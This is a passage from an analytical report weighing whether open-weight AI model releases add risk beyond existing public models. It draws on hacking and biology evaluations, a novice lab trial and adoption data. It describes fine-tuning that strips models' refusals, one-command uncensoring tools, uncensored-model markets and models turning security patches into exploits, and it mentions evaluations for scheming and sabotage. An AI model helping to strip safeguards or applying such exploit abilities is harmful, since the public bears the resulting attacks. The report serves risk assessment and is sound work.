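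Meta cited open-weight models when it played down Muse Spark's social-engineering score, as evidence that the closed release added little risk. The comparison was only a small part of Meta's case.

Developers of closed models have less need for the argument, because they can point to filters, monitoring and bans. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is organised around the areas of severe risk in Google's framework, such as cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups its tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses. Both approaches start from what the new model does, although a company could still consider other models when interpreting the results.

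### Inkling: a release justified by existing models

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio, and explained the decision 16 days later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was among the world's most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" to that of existing open-weight models.

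The company recognised that matching other models wouldn't be enough. A model can be no more capable than its rivals and still make harm easier, for instance because it understands images or more people can run it. Whether a release makes harm easier is a better question than the one OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, which was only whether the release would advance open models' biological capabilities.

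Thinking Machines tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous abilities in the same areas, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested their dangerous abilities again. It concluded from these tests that the models were comparable to existing open-weight models.

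That is a serious amount of work, but outsiders can't check the conclusion. Thinking Machines published no scores from the tests of dangerous abilities and didn't name the models it used as baselines. It also didn't say whether it had removed those models' refusals, or how big a difference would have counted as material. If it left the refusals in place, the comparison would have exaggerated Inkling's relative danger, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, so a tie would be reassuring. The software developer Simon Willison complained about the lack of detail the day after the release, calling the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US companies (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

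The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) measure refusals, not dangerous ability. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of one refusal test, FORTRESS, the highest of the open-weight models in the table. GLM 5.2 scored 71.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. These scores matter for people who use the model as released, but they are of little use for judging the risk from attackers, because the company accepts that nobody should treat refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model.

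The performance results offer some indirect support. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and computer use, while GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. Hacking draws on many of the same skills, so Inkling is unlikely to be better at it.

The inference is weaker for biology, partly because of Thinking Machines' own research. The company suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular training documents, which a developer could leave out without making the model less intelligent. If so, two models with similar general scores could differ a lot in how dangerous they are. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall, Inkling beat GLM 5.2 by 43.9% to 38.1%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, another public model, scored 57.0%. A general quiz can't show whether Inkling knows the facts that matter for weapons, though.

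### Did Inkling make dangerous abilities easier to use?

Thinking Machines answered its question about access by saying that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas. That answer is again about capability and does not address ease of use, which the company had just identified as a separate concern.

Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory in its most compact form. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model needs only 180 GB, which fits on one high-end chip, yet it slightly outscored Inkling on Terminal-Bench, by 64.7% to 63.8%. Because Inkling-Small runs on much less hardware, the proper baseline for it is another model of about its size. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which have only slightly more parameters, scored 63.7% and 61.8%. These results suggest that Inkling-Small didn't give people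 with modest hardware access to much more programming ability than they already had. Thinking Machines could have made the same argument about dangerous abilities if it had published those scores.

Images and audio are harder to assess. Kimi K2.6, which was already public, answered questions about images better than Inkling did, but the Inkling card gives no audio scores for any open-weight rival. The company tested whether Inkling could tell harmful requests in text, images and audio from harmless ones that looked similar. That test doesn't show whether somebody would find a dangerous task easier if they could show the model a picture of their equipment or talk to it while they worked.

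A bigger problem is that the case for releasing Inkling relied almost entirely on comparison with other models. Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines reported no danger threshold. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* promises that the company will later publish the conditions under which it would stop a release. The company's conclusion could be true even if Inkling and its unnamed baselines were all dangerous. That is plausible, given how well a public model had done on Meta's weapons tasks three months earlier.

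*A Safe Path to Open Weights* also recommends releasing models in stages, starting with limited API access and widening it as evidence comes in. Thinking Machines largely skipped this with Inkling. The outside testers had early access, but the public got the full weights on launch day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This fits the company's reasoning, since staging has no benefit if a release adds no risk. But if the comparison was mistaken, that mistake would also have removed the later safeguards that staging provides.

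### GLM-5.3: a large advance and a two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave selected security partners access and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

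Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, has an unusually informative comparison with other open-weight models. Its performance table includes several tests that measure hacking directly. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, DeepSeek-V4 Pro 83.3% and Kimi K3 80.0%. Chance could easily explain the 1.2-point lead over DeepSeek, so a developer looking for a tie could have cited this result alone.

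The gap was much larger on ExploitGym, where the model has to exploit flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, against 36 for Kimi K3 and 29 for Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, a difference too large to be noise. As in Meta's biology tests, models that nearly tied on an easier test differed widely on a harder one.

Z.AI prepared the models more evenly than OpenAI had. On ExploitGym, it ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in the same software, with the same settings and without web search. But the time limit favoured GLM-5.3, which Z.AI assumed could write 115 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, against 40 for Kimi K3. With a six-hour limit, Kimi K3's total rose from 36 to 70 and GLM-5.3's from 105 to 130. GLM-5.3's total was then less than twice Kimi K3's, down from nearly three times.

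An attacker who has downloaded a model can leave it running, so speed matters less than it does in the test. Comparing Kimi K3 after six hours with GLM-5.3 after two roughly corrects for speed, since each could have written about the same amount of text by then. GLM-5.3 still solved more tasks, 105 to 70. It therefore seems to have been a real advance in what people could download, although the best closed model in the table solved 293 tasks in six hours.

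Z.AI didn't use an argument from marginal risk to justify releasing GLM-5.3, and these results couldn't have supported one. Its stated concern was the model's hacking ability. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI staff helped write, vetted partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Access then widened, and Z.AI published the full weights once it had completed the safety evaluations and prepared for release.

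Z.AI's model page gives no results from the evaluation in those two weeks and no standard that the model had to meet, so readers can't tell whether it passed. A delay has some value, because defenders can use the model to find and patch flaws before everyone else gets it. But many organisations take far longer than two weeks to install a patch, and the model is just as capable when the delay ends. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept lasting controls on their strongest hacking models by requiring organisations to register for them. Z.AI gave up that option when it published the weights. Hugging Face later counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in one month.

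OpenAI never explained what it would have done if gpt-oss had been far ahead of other open models. Z.AI waited two weeks when it was in a similar position.

### How well did developers test the baseline models?

How much a comparison shows depends on what people know about the baseline. Developers have published little about what an attacker could do with several of the models that others now use as baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of tampering tests in the technical reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two of OpenAI's three open-weight baselines for gpt-oss. It also found none in the reports for Google's Gemma 3, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 and three other models.

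The finding uses data up to October 2025 and covers only what developers reported, which may be less than what they did. It is also limited to tests under tampering, so these developers may still have tested for dangerous abilities without tampering. But a company that wants to use R1 or Qwen3 as a baseline won't find a worst-case estimate in the original developer's report and has to make its own, which OpenAI declined to do.

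Outsiders have made some of the missing comparisons, usually after release. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Within about a week, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it level with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The center also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison.

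These results look more worrying than GLM-5.2's score on ExploitGym, where it solved only 39 of 869 tasks even with six hours. GLM-5.2 was probably much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which would explain the difference. Anyone who uses it as a baseline would therefore have to say which of the two abilities they mean.

Outside tests help the next developer, but they come too late to influence the release of the model they cover. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month when Thinking Machines included it in Inkling's performance table. If GLM-5.2 was also one of the unnamed safety baselines, Z.AI's decision to publish it helped Thinking Machines justify publishing Inkling.

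The models in a comparison may not be independent either. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A model trained on another model's answers may well pick up some of its abilities, so a similarity between Inkling and Kimi would be unsurprising. That similarity could be real and still not show whether Kimi was safe to release.

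### Did anyone repeat OpenAI's attacker-style training?

Thinking Machines repeated the first stage of OpenAI's test by training the refusals out of Inkling and Inkling-Small, and it credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test. It doesn't describe the second stage, in which OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically in biology and hacking. OpenAI wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it hoped its approach would guide later releases, and Inkling is the clearest case of that happening.

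Experts have adopted the idea of testing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning more readily than developers have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after such fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues say these tests are necessary before release. Z.AI's model page for GLM-5.3 reports no such tests, although Z.AI released the model before the publication of the framework its staff helped to write.

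*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* offers three explanations for the general lack of reporting: developers aren't doing the work, they are doing it without reporting it, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The third is not a convincing reason to skip the first stage, because OpenAI showed in August 2025 that it could remove refusals without damaging a model's general abilities, and a basic fine-tuning attack may cost only tens of dollars. An attack on a model as large as Inkling would cost more, but a company that could afford to train Inkling could afford that too. The second stage is far more demanding because it takes specialist data and staff who know the dangerous subject.

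Better documentation would at least distinguish between the first two explanations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would state whether tests confirmed that fine-tuning bypasses the safeguards, and how much effort that took. But numerical safety results would be optional, and without them nobody could use the checklist to compare models.

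GLM-5.3 is a strong reason to think the second stage is sometimes worth the trouble, even though it added little to gpt-oss's scores. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement to later training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks the model could solve in two hours. Axios reported that it included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, though Z.AI writes that the hacking skills developed faster than it expected.

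The two companies used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Z.AI also has far more skill and computing power than most attackers, but a well-resourced group could presumably have trained GLM-5.2's public weights to improve the same capabilities. For such a group, GLM-5.2 was already a more dangerous baseline than its scores suggested, and GLM-5.3 added less than the table suggests. For everyone else, Z.AI had done the difficult training and released the resulting model.

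## Do similar test scores show that a release adds little risk?

Similar scores support a release only if the tests measure how much the models would help someone cause harm and the models are about equally easy to get and use. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that it treated scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up.

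There is little evidence on whether the gpt-oss tests measured the right thing. The smaller gpt-oss model was also far easier to run than at least two of the three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison.

### What proxy tests leave out

Most of OpenAI's biology tests were proxy evaluations, which tested harmless skills that OpenAI considered bottlenecks, such as working out why an experiment failed. This was sensible, but answering a question about a bottleneck is easier than helping a novice get past it.

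In ProtocolQA, for example, the model starts with a description of what went wrong. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the correction by hand. Scientists also wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a bad answer.

Real projects also have many steps, so small differences in accuracy can compound. Suppose a project has 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of these projects (0.95^20), while someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67%. If two models' scores differ by three points, people could therefore finish almost twice as many projects with the better one. Most of the tests in these comparisons are too small to detect a three-point difference.

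A large difference in scores can also mean little difference in risk. If novices fail because they can't keep cells alive, and neither model helps with that, the higher-scoring model won't make them more likely to succeed. Similarly, Muse Spark solved most of the isolated steps in hacking tests but never completed an attack.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether high scores translate into practical help comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to learn tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had to figure out, without human guidance, which procedures and materials to use.

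Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

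Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group also reached the step. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

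The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone else do them.

These results are somewhat reassuring about gpt-oss. The AI group could use o3 and later GPT-5, and OpenAI had treated o3, a closed model, as a ceiling for gpt-oss. If those models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, gpt-oss probably wouldn't have either. The models in the trial had already outscored experts on several written tests, which is a reason to be more cautious about inferring danger directly from such scores.

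But the trial doesn't show that the models are harmless. It can't rule out that they more than double a novice's chance of success, which would matter a lot if the harm were a pandemic. No participant used a model that had been fine-tuned for malicious use or given specialist biology tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also covers only models from mid-2025. On the other hand, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

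The trial also weakens the argument that similar scores mean similar risk. A developer who claims that test scores are weak evidence of real danger can't easily use those scores to show that two models are equally dangerous. The scores could still rank models correctly even if they overstate how useful all of them are. The trial didn't test this, because it compared AI with no AI rather than one model with another.

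A trial that did compare two models would have to be much larger. If 6% of novices succeeded with one model and 12% with the other, researchers would need about 350 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers are unlikely to run a trial that large before each release. Measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, would require fewer people.

### The same ability in more hands

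Even if similar test scores correctly show that two models are equally capable, the new one can add risk if more people can use it.

Take 1,000 people who would misuse a model if they could. Only 100 of them can run the old model, but 600, including the original 100, can run the new one. As in the earlier invented case, assume that 3% of people succeed with web search alone and 6% succeed with either model. Before the release, the expected number of successes is

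100 × 6% + 900 × 3% = 33.

After the release, it is

600 × 6% + 400 × 3% = 48.

The number of people with access to a capable model rises sixfold, and so does the number of successes that AI adds, from 3 to 18. Total successes rise by 45%. Someone comparing test scores would estimate the added risk at zero.

The size of the effect depends on how much the model helps. If it made success only 1.4 times as likely, as in the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, the release would add 6 successes instead of 15. If it didn't help at all, wider access would add none.

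### What it takes to run each model

The hardware requirements of gpt-oss and its rivals differed greatly. The figures below for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 come from vLLM's guides *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1* and *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*. vLLM is a popular program that runs AI models.

| Model | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | One data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory |
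| DeepSeek-R1 | Eight H200 data-centre chips, or four newer B200 chips for a compressed version |
| Kimi K2 | Sixteen H800 data-centre chips |

The chips aren't identical, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. The guides are also written for people who want a fast service that can handle long documents. A patient attacker could manage with less hardware by compressing the model further and accepting slower answers. According to the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, a later version of Kimi K2 needs eight chips when compressed, half as many as the original.

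There is a big difference between a cluster of data-centre chips and one chip, and an even bigger one between a data-centre chip and a good laptop. OpenAI's tests of the 120b model can show that the less capable 20b model is below a danger threshold, but not that it adds little to what people can already run on a laptop.

The gap in ability between the two gpt-oss models also depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, the scientific reasoning test, OpenAI reports 71.5% for the 20b model and 80.1% for the 120b model. Their ratings in programming contests with tools were much closer, at 2,516 and 2,622. The smaller model is therefore more likely to substitute for the larger one in hacking than in biology.

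OpenAI could have compared gpt-oss-20b with other small models. People had already published uncensored models with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on R1's answers, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites two of them. OpenAI didn't test either. The two models might have been nearly as useful to an attacker as gpt-oss-20b, or much less useful.

### Other differences that scores can hide

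A model's errors can matter as much as its score. Two models might each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one responds "I don't know" to the rest while the other makes up answers. An expert might get similar value from both, but a novice could waste weeks on the second model's false answers.

Ease of fine-tuning matters too, though less than it used to for removing refusals. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), removing refusals once required knowledge of a model's internal workings, but a free tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command. The number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Teaching a model new dangerous skills is still harder than removing refusals, and it costs more for a large model than for a small one.

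Tools can also make one model more useful than another. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web, run Python code and call other software, and published basic programs that connect the model to these tools. A user can build similar connections for another model, but this takes time and skill.

Two models that tie in English could also differ widely in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, which would change who can misuse them. On a general knowledge test, gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort scored 84.6% in French, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. OpenAI compared gpt-oss by language only with its own closed models, so its results don't show whether gpt-oss gave Swahili speakers anything that existing open-weight models didn't.

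A model's licence can affect how widely legitimate users spread it. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets companies modify and sell it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) partly attributes Llama 3's popularity to its permissive licence. The more companies host, adapt and repackage a model, the easier it becomes for everybody to use, including criminals, whom a licence won't stop.

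### How widely people adopted gpt-oss

By early 2026, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its age and size. They found that gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 were well below theirs. Benchmark scores alone would not have predicted such a large difference.

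However, downloads are a poor count of users. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Other measures also give different results. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among AI research papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, only 0.7% used gpt-oss, compared with 22.0% for Qwen. Researchers may have chosen their models before gpt-oss came out, but its popularity clearly varied between groups of users.

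Counting only downloads of the developer's own copy leaves out people who use modified versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models made by fine-tuning an existing one account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face.

This evidence shows that a developer can't infer a model's reach from its scores, though it doesn't show that gpt-oss increased misuse. A developer can estimate reach before release from the model's size, licence and ease of installation, and say how the estimate affects its view of the risk.

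### Can't misusers rent the older models?

The best reply to the hardware argument is that people can rent chips by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* estimated in 2026 that serving R1 cost $0.34 per million tokens (enough text for several books). That figure assumes a busy service, so one person renting eight chips would pay far more per token, but price is not much of an obstacle for someone who is happy to use a hosted copy.

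People do use large open-weight models this way. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026, DeepSeek's models accounted for 31.1% of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting AI models. Misusers may not have to remove the refusals themselves. 10a Labs found that the service Venice.ai sold access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

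If renting let 500 people use the old model in the invented example, instead of 100, there would be 45 successes before the release and 48 after it. The new model would then add 3 successes instead of 15.

This reply works well for gpt-oss-120b. Few people own an 80 GB data-centre chip, so most would have to rent hardware or use a hosted copy whichever model they chose. The reply works less well for gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a laptop. Someone who runs it that way doesn't need an account or a payment card, and no host can notice what they are doing, so a hosted R1 is not a full substitute for an attacker who cares about secrecy.

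### Could a safer model displace a less safe one?

Another defence of a new release is that it may draw people away from models with weaker safeguards. As released, gpt-oss refused OpenAI's questions about creating biological threats, whereas DeepSeek-R1 refused few of the dangerous biology requests in Meta's tests. The release would prevent harm if someone with harmful intentions picked gpt-oss because it is popular and gave up when it refused.

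The argument depends on the person giving up, but they could go back to R1 or download a version of gpt-oss without refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of such versions appeared after the release. Displacement is most plausible for impulsive people with little skill, and least plausible for the determined attackers OpenAI had in mind when it tested malicious fine-tuning.

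There is little evidence that gpt-oss displaced its rivals. Monthly downloads of Qwen models rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, more than twice the combined total for eight other leading developers, including OpenAI. Qwen might have grown faster without gpt-oss, but Lambert and Brand's totals can't show whether it would have, because they don't track which models individual users switch between.

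Among uncensored models, the share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, just before gpt-oss was released. It then fluctuated between 43% and 51%, according to 10a Labs. Gpt-oss may have taken a little of that share, but other Western models may have too. Either way, replacing one uncensored model with an equally capable one doesn't reduce the risk.

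### Defenders get the model too

Wider access helps defenders as well as attackers. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that searches for software flaws. Google also used a model to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders have an advantage here because they have better access to their own systems.

So even if six times as many attackers can run a model, it might reduce harm overall, provided enough defenders use it to patch their software. But organisations patch slowly, and small ones may not use the model at all. A developer who relies on this benefit should explain who will use the model defensively and how soon.

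The argument is weaker in biology, because nobody can protect people against a new disease as quickly as they can patch software. Measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA can help, but they don't depend on defenders having the new model. Victims of fake sexual images gain almost nothing from access to the image generator.

Accessible models also have benefits unrelated to defence. OpenAI says open models could be especially useful for healthcare in places where cost and privacy are obstacles. These benefits come from the same low hardware requirements that give more attackers access. They may justify accepting some added risk, but they don't reduce it.

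### Which models do misusers choose?

The available evidence suggests that many people choose whichever model is convenient. Attackers may therefore not always use the most capable model, and developers may be wrong to concentrate on the highest public score.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored language model, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud and writing malware. About 30% of the 1,643 applications used Dolphin, a family of uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program that lets people install Dolphin with a single command. One developer built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a Dolphin version of Mixtral, an old Mistral model far weaker than those in OpenAI's comparison.

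The timing supports this explanation. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before the surge in new uncensored models. Small models were also popular with people who remove safeguards. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary computers, made up 41% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face.

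These counts rely on a language model's classification of the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. A public repository shows that somebody built a tool, but doesn't show whether anyone used it to cause harm, and skilled criminals are unlikely to publish their best work on GitHub. The study also provides little evidence about gpt-oss, which came out 19 months into the 26-month study period.

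Download figures show large demand for uncensored models but not how people use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The ten most popular each had about 2.6 million or more, which pulls up the average, so a typical model probably had far fewer downloads.

Evidence of actual harm is clearest for images. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People can adapt these generators to a particular purpose and share the result, and a test of the original model's abilities wouldn't account for that.

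The right baseline therefore depends on the attacker. For a well-funded group that can run any public model, it is the strongest one, but for someone with a laptop and little skill, it is the best model they could realistically install or rent.

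## What happens to the argument as public models improve?

The argument allows more dangerous releases as public models improve. Any release can raise the baseline for the next one, so developers who always compare with the best public model can publish steadily stronger models even if no single release is a large advance. In August 2025, gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack that OpenAI had it attempt without hints. In July 2026, government testers saw Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI was about to publish, complete a 32-step attack.

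### How far the baseline has moved

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months. So the public baseline has been rising at roughly the same pace as the closed frontier.

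gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on this index, lower than two of the models OpenAI compared it with, DeepSeek-R1 (142.2) and Qwen3 Thinking (145.8). Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is level with GPT-5 (150.0), the closed flagship OpenAI launched two days after gpt-oss. The scores are uncertain by several points either way, but the ranges for gpt-oss and Kimi K2.6 don't overlap.

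Kimi K2.6 also scores higher than o3 (147.3), the closed model OpenAI had used as a ceiling. A developer who wants to publish a competitive open-weight model can probably no longer argue that it is safe because it is weaker than o3.

The baseline is rising for people with ordinary computers too. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

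### Hacking: the best-measured danger

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss tested no other open-weight model at hacking, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since published a comparison. In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, and 49.5% on Cybench. The version of R1 that OpenAI had used as a baseline scored 36.0% and 35.5%. So gpt-oss probably raised the public baseline in hacking, though CAISI's table doesn't include Qwen3 or the original Kimi K2, which might have scored closer to gpt-oss.

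The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested later models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the two open-weight models it tested lag the frontier by four to seven months. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

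Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models, which completed an average of 28.5 steps of The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Hacking results from outside testers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | On separate tasks, similar to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from five months earlier |
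| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | On separate tasks, similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier; reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, in tests by the security firm Irregular |

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the last result, which was the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could also attack real software. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after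 the fixes were published but before users received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release.

The current lag in months doesn't predict how far behind open-weight models will be in the future. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the newer GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI and still found a longer lag than AISI's for separate tasks. AISI had warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

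Closed models have since advanced again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model could do the same in 2027, and the relative argument would then justify releasing other models that are equally capable.

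### Who measures the baseline

A developer can make the baseline look higher by choosing whose measurements to cite. V4 Pro is about two months behind the closed frontier according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind, level with GPT-5, according to CAISI (2026). CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that developers can't train for. A company that wanted to show its new model added little to V4 Pro would have a reason to cite DeepSeek's figures instead.

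Even government figures for the same model can differ. GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, but 21.4% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier. That difference is about half of a five-point equivalence margin, so the same testers should run the new model and the baseline together.

None of these series measures the baseline for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but the software tests are only indirect evidence about AI self-improvement. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered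 and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. It measures how models behave and how well their safeguards hold up, including safeguards against biological misuse, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That matters to a business choosing a model, but it is little help in estimating the baseline for a dangerous ability.

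The best public evidence in biology therefore comes from occasional tests done for developers' own release decisions, such as SecureBio's tests of R1 for OpenAI and Meta's tests of Kimi K2.5. This is a serious problem for the relative argument, because a developer who asks OpenAI's question about biology today has no independent, up-to-date baseline.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI itself raised the accumulation problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or even Critical "without any clear step change", and that even small open models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

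Suppose the best public model scores 40% on a test of some dangerous ability, and experts agree that a model becomes dangerous at 60%. A rule lets developers publish a model if it scores no more than five points above the best public one. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last, every release follows the rule, but the fifth model reaches 60%.

| Release | Score | Lead over the best public model | Lead over the original 40% |
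|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 4 points | 4 points |
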